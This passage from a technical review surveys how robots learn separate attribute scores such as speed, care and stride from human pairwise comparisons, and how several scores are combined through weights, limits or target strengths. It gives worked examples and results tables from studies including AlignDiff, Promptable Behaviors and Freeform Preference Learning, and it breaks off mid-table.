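The simplest design trains a separate network for each attribute. Adding an attribute leaves the existing scores unchanged, but each network has to learn what a cup or a person looks like using only the answers about its own attribute. Synonyms are also a problem. Torne and colleagues point out that annotators may write "speed", "fast" or "efficient" for the same thing, which would produce three networks, each trained on a third of the answers.

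A single network can instead have several outputs, one per attribute. *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses this design. The outputs share most of the network, so comparisons of speed can also help the network represent the movements that matter for stride length. However, adding an attribute requires a new output and more training.

In the remaining design, the network takes the attribute's name as an input and returns one score. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) supplied the name either as a position in a list or as numbers that a pretrained language model computes from a description. The numbers for "fast" and "speed" should be similar, so answers about one can improve the score for the other. A network that uses descriptions might also score an attribute missing from its training data, but Guan and colleagues used them only as a substitute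 for list positions. The two versions performed about equally well.

None of these papers compares all three designs on the same data. The choice may matter little if the list of attributes is short and fixed, but if annotators can write their own attributes, the natural design is the one that takes attribute names as input.

### Relative Behavioral Attributes

Guan and colleagues observe that people often know how they want a robot to change, even if they can't define the whole task. For example, someone may want a household robot to walk more softly and take smaller steps at night. Developers train the attribute scores once, and any number of users can then ask for more or less of each attribute.

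The attribute-strength estimator gives each state $s$ a number for attribute $\alpha$ and adds these up over the trajectory $\tau$:

$$\zeta(\tau, \alpha) = \sum_{s \in \tau} f(s, e_\alpha),$$

where $e_\alpha$ represents the attribute's name. Developers put recordings in order for each attribute, and the Bradley-Terry loss fits $f$ to that order. A single state can't show some attributes, such as unsteady movement, so for that task the researchers combined five consecutive states into one.

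A second network learns a reward for reaching a target, a list of desired strengths $v$. Its training needs no human answers. The computer draws three recordings and uses the strengths of one as the target. It labels whichever of the other two has strengths closer to the target as preferred, unless the distances are almost equal. After training on many such triples, the network gives each step a reward that depends on the target.

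Suppose the target is the six-second trip from the earlier example, which scored 8 for speed and 7 for care. The clean trip (5 and 9) is at a distance of $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2} = 3.6$, and the hasty trip (9 and 3) is at $\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2} = 4.1$, so the clean trip is closer. But if all the care scores were half as large, the distances would be 3.2 and 2.2, and the hasty trip would be closer. The scale of each score therefore acts as an implicit weight. How reliably raters judge an attribute affects its scale, so an attribute they find hard to judge may count for less.

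The robot uses binary search to find the right target. Suppose speed scores range from 0 to 10 and the user's ideal is about 7. The robot first shows a speed of 5, and the user asks for more. It then shows 7.5, and the user asks for less. Next it shows 6.25, and the user asks for more. These three answers narrow the range to between 6.25 and 7.5. But plain binary search can't recover from a mistake. If the user wrongly asks for less at the start, the search never goes above 5 again.

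Guan and colleagues also tried a version without target strengths. Its reward model receives the current trajectory and a request, such as "softer", and rewards a small but noticeable change in that attribute while the others stay the same. This version can handle a growing list of attributes more easily, but it succeeded less often, and developers have to find pairs of recordings that differ by the right amount.

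The tests covered four simulated tasks:

- a two-legged robot, with step size and softness as attributes;
- an arm lifting an object, with speed and unsteadiness;
- a car changing lanes, with sharpness of steering and distance to the car behind;
- a snake, with the width of its bends, compression and speed.

For each task, the researchers drew 20 target behaviours and counted the answers needed to get close to them, up to a limit of 500. The baseline learned one overall score from pairwise choices. The table shows the results for the version with target strengths, with the number of answers averaged over successful attempts.

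| Task | Success, attribute requests | Answers | Success, overall choices | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |
| Lifting arm | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 160 |
| Lane change | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162 |
| Snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | not given |

When the researchers required five to ten times more precision, success with attribute requests fell to between 55% and 80%, compared with 5% to 35% for overall choices.

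These savings don't count the developers' work. To learn two attributes, the method needed about 200 recordings, ranked on each attribute. Fully ranking 200 recordings through pairwise comparisons takes at least about 1,245 answers per attribute, or roughly 2,500 for two. In the walking task, each user saves about 81 answers, so it would take about 31 users to make up for the developers' answers. The method therefore makes more sense for a product with many customers than for one person teaching one robot.

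The test also suited the method. Every target was a combination of the named attributes, so the simulated user never wanted anything outside the list. In the walking task, a program gave the answers and judged softness by how fast the feet moved and landed. According to Dong and colleagues, the published code picks the best behaviour from a large set that existing policies produce, instead of training a new policy. The results are good evidence that requests about attributes narrow a search quickly, but they don't show how well people can make such requests.

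Most failures occurred near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one case, the target for step size rose from 18.51 to 18.62 but the robot's steps didn't get longer, so the search got stuck. The strength estimator still tracked the measured attributes well at the extremes, which suggests that the target reward is the weak part. That reward has to order the recordings correctly for every possible target, while the estimator needs only one order per attribute.

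Guan and colleagues also tested whether a computer could discover attributes without labels. The method they tried grouped similar clips but didn't arrange them in any meaningful order, so people still had to supply the attributes.

### AlignDiff

Dong and colleagues hired 100 crowd workers to compare three-second clips of three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The workers labelled 4,000 pairs of clips per robot, choosing left, right or equal for each attribute. The walker's five attributes were speed, stride length, torso height, preference for the left or right leg, and "humanness", meaning how closely its movement resembled a person's.

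The strength model scores the whole clip at once instead of adding up scores for single states. The researchers rescale each attribute so that the weakest recording in the data has a strength of 0 and the strongest has 1. On 800 held-out pairs for the walker, the model correctly predicted people's answers 92% of the time for speed, 93% for torso height, 83% for stride, 82% for leg preference and 88% for humanness. These figures are slightly optimistic because each is the best result on the test pairs at any point in training. With 800 training pairs instead of 3,200, accuracy fell to 79% for humanness but barely changed for the other attributes.

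The strength model then labels all the recordings, and a diffusion model learns to generate trajectories with given strengths. At each step of noise removal, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the target strengths and once without them. The planner exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon_{\text{with target}} - w\,\epsilon_{\text{without target}},$$

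with $w = 1.5$. A larger $w$ makes the robot change its behaviour faster but can produce movements it can't carry out. The planner generates several candidate trajectories from the robot's current state and chooses the one whose strengths are closest to the target. The robot takes the first action, and planning starts again.

Users don't have to set a target for every attribute. The network has a separate signal for attributes left unset, because a target of zero already means "as little as possible". Without this signal, a measure of how closely the walker matched its targets fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

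People can also type a request such as "Please move faster". The system finds the closest sentence in a stored list and moves the strength halfway towards 1 for an increase or halfway towards 0 for a decrease. Starting from 0.5, two requests for more speed give 0.75 and then 0.875. A request to slow down then gives 0.44, which is slower than at the start. Binary search would have gone to 0.81, because it would have kept 0.75, which was too slow, as a lower limit.

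For the human evaluation, the researchers set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and asked people to order the three shuffled videos. They collected 2,160 questionnaires from 424 people. They compared their method with two kinds of imitation and an improved version of the target-strength reward from Guan and colleagues. All the methods used the same strength model, so the comparison tests how well each one produces the requested behaviour.

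| Robot | AlignDiff, human answers | AlignDiff, computed answers | Best alternative, human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95% | 85% | 33% |
| Walker | 94% | 70% | 59% |
| Humanoid | 66% | 66% | 28% |

The computed answers came from physical measurements in the simulator. Human answers led to clearer differences for the hopper and the walker, perhaps because people notice features of a movement that a single measurement doesn't capture. The evaluation shows that people could see the requested changes, but it didn't measure whether they liked them.

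Planning is also slow. Reducing the steps of noise removal from ten to five cut the time to compute each action from 0.29 to 0.15 seconds and hardly affected the results. The clips the workers watched ran at about 30 actions per second, so even the faster setting is too slow to control such a robot in real time.

### Uni-RLHF and work on real arms

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a shared platform for collecting several kinds of human feedback, including attribute comparisons. Their attribute experiment used a simulated walker and the same five attributes as AlignDiff. They trained a policy with a target-strength reward and changed the targets every 200 steps, and the walker's speed and torso height changed with them. Five people then watched clips with humanness set to 0.1, 0.6 and 1. All five picked out the most human-like clip, and four picked out the least human-like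 one. This test was very small, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their large-scale experiments covered only overall comparisons.

In 2026, Torne and colleagues used attribute comparisons to train a physical robot, a Franka arm, on household tasks such as folding shorts.

### More isn't always better

In AlignDiff, a leg preference of 0.9 makes the walker rely on its left leg, and 0.1 makes it rely on its right. It walks normally at about 0.5, so a robot that maximised this score would limp. The earlier examples with the cup treated extra speed as an advantage, but a user may want moderate speed too. As in the mini-golf example, no weight on speed can make a moderate speed the best one. A target can, for example with the score

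$$-(v - v^*)^2,$$

where $v$ is the trip's strength and $v^*$ is the user's ideal. If three trips have speeds of 9, 5 and 1 and the ideal is 5, they score −16, 0 and −16.

The wording of the question determines what the model learns. "Which trip is faster?" asks about strength, while "Which trip has the better speed?" asks about value. Someone who likes moderate speed will answer the second question by choosing the trip closer to that speed, and a reward model can fit those answers with a score that peaks at that person's preferred speed. People with different ideals can still agree on which trip is faster, so they can share a strength model, but each user then has to find their own target.

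Normal behaviour isn't necessarily at the middle of the scale either. Suppose a strong limp on the left leg has a raw score of 6, a normal walk 0 and a slight limp on the right leg −2. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, the normal walk is at 0.25. A user who asks for 0.5, expecting a normal walk, will get a limp. Showing users the behaviour, as binary search does, is therefore safer than asking them for a number.

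### When attributes overlap

AlignDiff's instructions to raters show how two attributes can overlap. They define stride as the maximum distance between the feet, but also tell raters to mark a robot as weaker on stride if it falls, shakes or stands unsteadily. The definition of humanness includes the same rule. A low stride score can therefore mean short steps or a fall, and a user who asks for short steps may get an unstable robot.

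Humanness also overlaps with leg preference. When Dong and colleagues set humanness to 0.5, the walker relied on one leg, like a person with an injury. The model may therefore be unable to combine moderate humanness with equal use of both legs.

Overlap between attributes also distorts distances to a target. If "speed" and "efficiency" measure the same thing, a trip that is too slow is penalized twice. Physical links between attributes are harder to remove. A walker's torso drops when its legs are far apart, so it can't combine a very long stride with a very high torso. Clearer definitions won't change that, but recordings in which attributes vary as independently as possible help the model separate them.

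### When raters disagree about a name

One rater may take "careful" to mean that no water spills, and another that the arm stays away from people. A model given only the word will mix the two meanings, just as an overall score mixes different people's priorities.

To measure consistency, Dong and colleagues had three of their workers judge the same 100 pairs of walker clips. The table shows how often all three gave the same answer.

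| Attribute | All answers | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84% | 99% |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% |
| Leg preference | 79% | 97% |
| Torso height | 77% | 91% |
| Humanness | 72% | 86% |

Most of the raters' disagreements were about whether two clips were equal. When they chose a side, they nearly always agreed on speed and agreed least often on humanness, the hardest attribute to define. If they had guessed at random between the two sides, all three would have agreed 25% of the time. But there were only three raters, they had done the job before, and they worked from written definitions. Raters would probably agree less on a word such as "careful" without a definition.

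Worked examples may help. In a driving task where crowd workers made overall comparisons, Yuan and colleagues gave them five examples with explanations and discarded the answers of those who did badly on test questions. Agreement with the researchers' own answers reached 98%. These steps make the data more consistent, partly by removing answers from people who understood the task differently.

### When an overall impression affects every answer

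A rater who likes the clean trip may also call it faster than the hasty one, even though it was slower. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Suppose the hasty trip leads by 2 in speed, so a rater should call it faster 88% of the time. If liking the clean trip takes 1.5 off that lead, the figure falls to 62%. The speed score then partly measures how much people like the trip, and collecting more answers from the same raters won't correct it. In the extreme case, the answers to all five attribute questions reflect only which trip the rater prefers overall.

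AlignDiff provides some evidence against a strong halo effect for simple attributes. When workers chose a side, their answers matched the simulator's measurements 97% of the time for speed and 98% for torso height. There is no such measurement for humanness, where an overall impression is more likely to matter. Agreement between raters can't rule out a halo effect, because raters who share an overall impression will also agree with each other. A better test would have different people judge each attribute, then check whether the scores are less closely related than when one person judges them all.

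## How are several attribute scores turned into one behaviour?

A robot with separate scores for speed and care still has to act in one way, so someone must decide how to trade one off against the other. An engineer can fix a weight for each attribute before training, set a limit that some attributes must meet, or train one policy that takes the weights as an input so that users can change them later. Weights are hard to choose because scores learned from comparisons have no common scale. In simulation, policies respond to changes in the attribute weights, but most current policies don't follow a preference stated in words unless their training included examples of it.

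### A fixed weighted sum

The simplest rule trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi), \qquad J_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[S_k(\xi)\right].$$

$S_k(\xi)$ is the score of trajectory $\xi$ for attribute $k$, and $J_k(\pi)$ is the policy's average score for that attribute. The weights $w_k$ are zero or more and add up to 1. Once the engineer has fixed them, the weighted sum works like any other overall score. Changing the trade-off requires retraining the policy.

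A weighted sum can miss some points on the Pareto front. On a chart of speed against care, all behaviours with the same total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Raising the total moves the line outwards, and the winning behaviour is the last one it touches. If the front bulges outwards everywhere, each point on it wins for some choice of weights. If the front has a dent, the line always passes the points inside the dent before it reaches the last behaviour, so no choice of weights selects them.

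In an earlier example, three trips had speed and care scores of 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10. The balanced trip lies in a dent because it scores below 5 and 5, the point halfway between the other two. If it scored 6 and 6, it would win at any weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.6.

The dent doesn't matter if people care only about averages. A robot that chooses between the two extreme trips by coin toss averages 5 for speed and 5 for care, which beats the balanced trip's 4 and 4. But someone who asks for a moderately careful robot probably doesn't want one that is reckless half the time. The engineer can get the balanced trip by scoring each trip by the lower of its two attribute scores, or by setting a target strength for both attributes.

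### A limit on some attributes

With a limit, the policy maximises one attribute while the others stay above a minimum:

$$\max_\pi J_1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\pi) \geq c_k \ \text{ for } k = 2, \ldots, K.$$

For an attribute such as spillage, where less is better, the limit is a maximum. The household in an earlier example set a limit of 10 millilitres on the average spill, which ruled out its fast policy and selected the moderate one.

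No penalty per millilitre would give the same result. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per millilitre, the slow policy scores 3 for its speed and loses nothing, the moderate one scores $5 - 10\lambda$ and the fast one scores $9 - 20\lambda$. The fast policy wins when $\lambda$ is below 0.3 and the slow one wins when it is above. At exactly 0.3, both score 3 and the moderate policy scores 2.

A common training method adjusts the penalty automatically, raising $\lambda$ when the policy spills more than the limit and lowering it when the policy spills less. Here $\lambda$ would move up and down around 0.3, and the robot would switch between fast and slow. As before, an equal mix of the two meets the limit and is faster than the moderate policy, but half of its trips spill 20 millilitres on average. A household that objects to any large spill needs a limit on each trip instead of on the average.

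Limits are easiest to set for attributes with physical units. A learned care score has no fixed zero point, so a limit of "at least 3" is meaningless by itself. An engineer could show people recordings ordered by care score, ask where the trips become acceptable, and use the score at that point as the limit.

### Scores on different scales

Weights have a similar problem. Suppose raters compare two trips, and 95% of them call the first one safer while 73% call the second one faster. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these shares correspond to score gaps of about 2.9 for safety and 1.0 for speed. With equal weights, safety therefore counts about three times as much as speed in this comparison, and the first trip gets the higher overall score. The safety gap is larger because raters found that difference easier to judge, although none of them said that safety was more important. For the two gaps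 to cancel out, speed would need a weight of about 0.75 and safety about 0.25.

The imbalance grows as agreement rises. A gap of 4.6 corresponds to 99% agreement and a gap of 6.9 to 99.9%. If all the raters agree, a wider gap always fits their answers better, so the gap depends on how long training lasts and how strongly it penalises large scores. An obvious but trivial difference, such as one second on a clock in the corner of the video, could then outweigh a serious one that is hard to see, such as how close the arm came to someone's face. For language models, *ParetoHqD* (2025) similarly identifies training on imbalanced reward scores as a weakness of methods that serve several objectives.

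The usual remedy is to standardise each score:

$$z_k(\xi) = \frac{S_k(\xi) - m_k}{s_k},$$

where $m_k$ is the average score for attribute $k$ over a set of recordings and $s_k$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Equal weights then treat one standard deviation of speed as worth one standard deviation of safety.

This makes the trade-off depend on the recordings. In the example, suppose the standard deviation is 2 for safety and 1 for speed. The first trip leads by 1.45 standard deviations in safety and trails by 1.0 in speed, so it wins. If the engineer then adds many dangerous trips to the data and the standard deviation for safety rises to 4, safety gets half as much weight, so the first trip's lead in safety shrinks to about 0.7 and the second trip wins. Rescaling each score to run from 0 to 1, as Dong and colleagues did in AlignDiff, is even more sensitive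 to the recordings, because a single extreme one can set the scale.

Fitting the weights to people's overall choices avoids most of the problem. If the safety scores are three times too large, the fitted weight on safety can be a third of what it would otherwise be. This method requires some overall comparisons as well as the attribute comparisons.

### One policy for many weights

A weight-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, w)$ receives the weights as an input along with the state. Training maximises

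$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim D}\left[\sum_k w_k J_k\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \cdot, w)\big)\right],$$

where $D$ is a distribution over possible weights. At the start of each practice attempt, the computer draws random weights, gives them to the policy and uses them to add up the rewards. The policy gradually learns which behaviour suits which weights, and a user can later change the weights without any further training. It still maximises a weighted sum, so it can't reach the dents in the front either.

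In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained such a policy for robots that use camera images to search simulated houses for an object. They wrote rewards for five attributes: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and safety (avoiding collisions and places where the robot could get stuck). They trained the policy in 10,000 houses and tested it with 100 attempts in 67 new ones. The table shows the results when one attribute had four times the weight of each of the others.

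| Attribute with extra weight | Success | Average steps | Safety score | House exploration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 86 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Saving time | 56% | 52 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Short path | 65% | 115 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| House exploration | 68% | 159 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Object exploration | 65% | 95 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Safety | 50% | 52 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

Safety and exploration each scored highest when given extra weight, so the policy responded to the weighting. A conventional policy with one fixed reward succeeded 61% of the time. The researchers also trained a separate policy for each priority, which took far more computing, and the one for house exploration succeeded only 20% of the time. The attribute scores are standardised across the methods, so they rank the settings by safety but don't measure how safe each one was.

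Extra weight on safety also made the robot find the object less often. An attempt ends when the robot declares that it has finished or after 500 steps. The attempts averaged 52 steps, so at most about one in ten can have reached the limit, and most of the failures must have come from the robot stopping without having found the object. Stopping early also leaves fewer chances to bump into things, which may partly explain the higher safety score. Hwang and colleagues treat success as a default expectation and leave it out of the five attributes, but asking for more safety may make the robot succeed less often.

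### Finding a user's weights

Hwang and colleagues then kept the policy fixed and compared several ways to find the five weights. From a demonstration, the computer looks for the weights that make the person's actions most probable:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \left[-\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t, w)\right].$$

From pairwise choices, it fits the weights with the Bradley-Terry model. From a written request, ChatGPT proposes them.

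In the group comparisons, each side shows several trajectories that the policy produced with the same weights. A single trajectory can be unusually quick or clumsy by chance, so a group gives a better idea of how the policy usually behaves with those weights.

The researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical, to measure how closely the estimated weights matched those chosen by experts. People also saw pairs of trajectories made for different situations, such as an urgent search or a quiet one at night, and chose which trajectory better suited a given situation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

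| Source of the weights | Answers | Similarity to experts' weights | People chose the intended trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| Single pairs | 50 | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| Groups of two | 25 | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| Groups of five | 10 | 0.86 | 58.8% |
| ChatGPT, reasoning step by step | 1 | 0.61 | 60.0% |

With five attributes, equal weights have a similarity of at least 0.45 to any possible set of weights, so the estimate from fifty ordinary comparisons was worse than equal weights. With 500 comparisons, the estimate's similarity rose to 0.90.

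Groups of two did best on both measures. They needed half as many answers as single pairs, but each answer required watching four trajectories instead of two, so people watched 100 trajectories either way. Even with the best method, people picked the intended trajectory only 65% of the time. The demonstration came closer than ChatGPT to the experts' weights, but people recognised its trajectories less often, so weights close to the experts' don't guarantee a visible difference in behaviour.

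### Learning the scores under stated weights

The attribute rewards in Promptable Behaviors are hand-written. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn them from comparisons in which the question includes the weights. For example, if speed counts for 70% and care for 30%, which clip is better? The reward model gives each clip one score per attribute, and the probability of an answer is

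$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k w_k \left(S_k(\sigma^1) - S_k(\sigma^2)\right)}}.$$

Suppose the first clip leads by 3 in speed and trails by 2 in care. With weights of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on care, the weighted lead is 1.5, and the model predicts an 82% chance that the rater will choose the first clip. If the weights are swapped, the lead is −0.5 and the chance falls to 38%. When one attribute has all the weight, the question becomes an ordinary comparison on that attribute.

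Questions with mixed weights could help with the problem of scale, because each answer depends on how an advantage in speed compares with an advantage in care. However, a human rater would have to know what the percentages refer to. A 70% weight on speed doesn't specify how many seconds saved would make up for one spilled millilitre, so each rater would have to decide that themselves.

The experiments avoided this difficulty by using a program with access to the true rewards. In each round, it compared 300 pairs of clips under each of ten sets of weights. Those 3,000 answers would be a lot of work for people.

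On a simulated highway, where the attributes were speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions, a policy trained on learned scores did better than one trained on the true rewards. Training on learned scores also gave higher average results in an energy-storage task. It roughly matched training on the true rewards in two of three standard test problems, but covered less of the Pareto front in the third. Mu and colleagues note that the policy trained on the true highway rewards improved at first, then got much worse and recovered slowly. Since the program derived all its answers from those same true rewards, the advantage of learned scores on the highway may come from more stable training.

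Mu and colleagues also prove that comparisons can in principle find the whole Pareto front, including the dents. A perfect rater compares every pair of policies on each attribute, and the algorithm discards any policy that another one beats on every attribute. Comparing every pair is possible for a short list of policies but not for the unlimited number that a neural network can produce. The method they tested uses weighted sums instead.

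### Adding weights to a pretrained robot model

Yang, Wu and Jing (2026), in *MO-VLA*, applied the idea to a vision-language-action model. They first trained the model to imitate demonstrations. They then froze the part that interprets images and text, and used trial and error in simulation to train the part that chooses actions. The weights enter through a small network that rescales and shifts the numbers inside the action part:

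$$\tilde h = \delta(w) \odot h + \beta(w),$$

where $h$ is a list of internal numbers and $\odot$ multiplies two lists item by item. At the start, $\delta$ is about 1 and $\beta$ is about 0, so the robot behaves as it did after imitation. A penalty for departing from the imitation policy keeps it close to the demonstrations, and this penalty weakens as training goes on.

A language model turns the user's request into a task and a set of weights. "Open the drawer carefully" becomes "open the drawer", with weights of 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety. When the request changed in five steps from "rapidly" to "precisely", the efficiency reward fell and the safety reward rose. At the two extremes, the policy came close to policies trained for only one of the rewards.

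Across eight simulated tasks, the model that followed the weights had an average success rate of 90%, compared with 88% for a model fine-tuned on task completion alone and 64% for imitation. Following the weights therefore didn't seem to reduce success overall, but results varied by task. For closing a drawer, the success rate was 81% with weights and 89% without them.

The names of the rewards can mislead. "Safety" means using little energy and moving smoothly, so it doesn't depend on whether people are nearby. "Efficiency" includes completing the task. An arm that never moved would earn a perfect safety reward, and if safety had all the weight, only the penalty for departing from the demonstrations would favour opening the drawer. It would be clearer to require completion and apply the weights only to how the robot completes the task.

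Language models can also write the attribute rewards. In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration* (Liu, Kong and Zhang, 2026), a short student abstract, language models propose several partial rewards, and the method fits their weights to human preferences. The method also steers each policy update in a direction that is Pareto-optimal for the partial rewards. Liu and colleagues report better results than with expert-written rewards on most tasks. An advantage over a single neural score is that people can read the partial rewards and their weights. However, fitting the weights can't add an attribute that the language models left out.

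### Do current policies follow stated preferences?

Most users will state a preference in words instead of numbers. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 312 simulated tasks to test whether robots take such preferences into account. Some preferences concern the arm's motion, such as staying away from the stove. Others concern how the robot carries out a step, such as holding a mug by its handle. The rest describe the user and affect which object or place the robot should choose. For example, if the user likes to protect table surfaces, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

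The benchmark scores task success and preference satisfaction separately. Each attempt gets a satisfaction mark of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and a failed task always gets 0. Li and colleagues tested six vision-language-action models that had not been trained on preferences. The table shows results for the strongest, $\pi_{0.5}$, before and after they fine-tuned it on demonstrations that followed the preferences.

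| Kind of preference | Success before | Satisfaction before | Success after | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| Way of doing a step | 100.0% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| Choice based on the user | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the robot nearly always completed tasks that came with preferences about motion or method, but it mostly ignored the preferences. Fine-tuning worked well in familiar scenes, but when the same tasks and preferences appeared in a new layout, success fell from 85% to 37% overall and satisfaction from 82% to 28%.

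The fine-tuned model also had difficulty with requests that only hinted at a preference, such as "Guests will use them immediately" instead of "speed up". It succeeded on 44% of these requests. Mixing ordinary demonstrations into the training raised this to 73%, but success on tasks with motion preferences fell from 90% to 67%.

The model also combined preferences poorly. After learning two preferences separately, it completed the task and satisfied both in only 25% of attempts. When a preference was incompatible with the task, the robot completed the task 33% of the time, followed the preference 29% of the time and did neither the rest of the time. Li and colleagues note that their scoring doesn't test how a robot should weigh preferences against each other or when it should ask the user.

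Training on a new task can also erase a robot's response to preferences. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on demonstrations labelled with paired styles, such as grasping an object low or high. When they tested it on new tasks, it followed the requested grasp height 88% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning on unlabelled demonstrations of the new task, success rose from 85% to 95%, but the robot followed the requested height only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

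This solution uses the labelled tasks to train both a policy and a recogniser that labels the style of each new demonstration. The policy then trains on the demonstrations with these labels. With this method, the robot followed the requested height 90% of the time and succeeded 95% of the time. A separate run with the true labels reached 96%, but labelling mistakes can't explain the difference because the recogniser had labelled every demonstration of this task correctly.

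Across five pairs of styles in simulation, the recogniser was right 96.4% of the time. The robot followed the request in 83.8% of attempts, compared with 59.4% for a policy trained without labels for the new tasks. Task success was almost the same for both.

Hong and colleagues also tested a real robot arm. It learned to pass near or far from an obstacle while carrying objects, then had to do the same while pushing a bowl. It also learned direct and bank shots in air hockey before moving on to billiards. It followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 without the labels.

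When requests combined two styles, Hong and colleagues' robot followed both 93.8% of the time, far more often than in Li and colleagues' test of combined preferences. However, Hong and colleagues' demonstrations included all four combinations, while Li and colleagues trained on each preference separately. Both studies also use fixed instructions such as "grasp low", which a robot can learn to follow without learning how much speed a user would give up for more care.

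### Who chooses the weights?

An engineer, the user or a language model can choose the weights, but they can tell little from the numbers without seeing the resulting behaviour. Suppose a user sets the weight on speed with a slider, and the robot can choose from three trips with the cup. The clean trip scores 5 for speed and 9 for care, the six-second trip scores 8 and 7, and the hasty trip scores 9 and 3.

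| Weight on speed | Trip with the highest total | Water spilled |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Clean | None |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Six-second | 5 ml |
| Above 0.8 | Hasty | 30 ml |

Moving the slider from 0.45 to 0.75 changes nothing, while moving it from 0.79 to 0.81 makes the robot spill six times as much. Real robots have more than three options, so the steps may be smaller, but equal movements of the slider can still have very unequal effects. The user would find it easier to watch the three trips and choose one. A language model that turns "carefully" into 0.7 hides the problem, because the user sees neither the number nor the alternatives.

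A single trajectory can also misrepresent a policy. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes one policy that produces good or bad results at random and another that is always mediocre. Comparing one trajectory from each can't show which policy the user prefers. The paper proposes showing the user a few trajectories from each policy, along with how often each one should count. With $k$ attributes, no more than $k + 1$ trajectories are needed to match a policy's average score on every attribute.

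A user travelling to the airport, for example, might compare a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise with a subway ride that always takes an hour. Shao and colleagues prove that the number of such comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only slightly faster than the number of attributes. Their proof assumes the user weighs average scores. The drive averages 54 minutes, so a user who weighed only average time would choose it, but someone with a flight to catch might well prefer the subway. To represent that choice, the designer would have to add an attribute such as the longest likely journey.

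The person who chooses the weights may also not be the one at risk. In Hwang and colleagues' example of an urgent search, saving time has a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0. A user in a hurry might accept that, but other people in the house might not. It would be better for the manufacturer to set limits on collisions and distance from people, and to use the user's weights only to choose among behaviours that meet those limits.

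## Which works better when the two approaches are tested side by side?

In a direct test on a real robot, attribute comparisons led to much better policies than overall comparisons. Torne and colleagues report an average success rate of 75% with attribute scores, and 33% or 34% with a single overall score. The advantage depends on the task and on how the policy uses the scores, and in one simulated task it was small enough that it could have been due to chance. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) found mixed results in simulated driving. People preferred one behaviour chosen through attribute comparisons to the winner of the overall comparisons, but they liked another behaviour chosen through attribute comparisons less than that winner.

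### How Freeform Preference Learning works

In the full form of Freeform Preference Learning, the method developed by Torne and colleagues, a rater watches two recordings side by side, types how they differ, such as in "speed" or "hygiene", and picks the better recording in each respect. The rater can also call a tie in some respect. Torne and colleagues drop ties, whereas Christiano and colleagues used them to move two scores closer together.

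One reward model learns all the attributes. It is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and it receives images from two cameras at 20 moments of the attempt, along with a question such as "What is the score for speed?" For each moment, it returns a number based on the images up to that point. The score of trajectory $\xi$ for the attribute named $l$ is the sum

$$S(\xi, l) = \sum_t r(o_{1:t}, l),$$

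where $o_{1:t}$ stands for the images so far. The Bradley-Terry loss then compares the two trajectories' scores for the same attribute. Because the attribute's name is an input, raters can choose their own words. In a task where the robot puts toast on a plate, raters used 41 different labels, which the researchers sorted into six topics.

The reward-conditioned policy starts from $\pi_{0.5}$, the pretrained model that mostly ignored stated preferences in Li and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers score every recording on every attribute, standardise the scores and add them to the written instruction. A toast recording might have a speed score of 0.5 and a hygiene score of −2.1, meaning the robot was a little faster than average and far less hygienic. At run time, the researchers enter the scores they want.

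The policy never adds the scores together, so it needs no weights, but someone still has to choose the target scores. A request for high scores on every attribute may describe behaviour that is absent from the policy's training data. If ten attributes varied independently along a bell curve, only about one recording in 100 million would be at least one standard deviation above average on all ten. Real attributes are often related, so the true proportion would be higher. Torne and colleagues list the choice of target scores as a problem for future work.

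### Four tasks on a real arm

The researchers used a Franka arm for four tasks. In the first, the arm sets a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery. In the second, it moves toast from a tray to a plate, with a spatula or with its gripper. In the third, it folds a pair of shorts in half three times. In the fourth, it puts a cube into a blue, orange or yellow bowl.

The test compared Freeform Preference Learning with two policies trained on a single score for "overall quality". One learned from overall comparisons of the same number of pairs as Freeform Preference Learning used. The other learned from many more pairs, so that the number of answers was roughly equal. Both were reward-conditioned in the same way as Freeform Preference Learning, which makes the test fairer.

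| Task | Pairs judged on attributes | Attributes | Overall comparisons in the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
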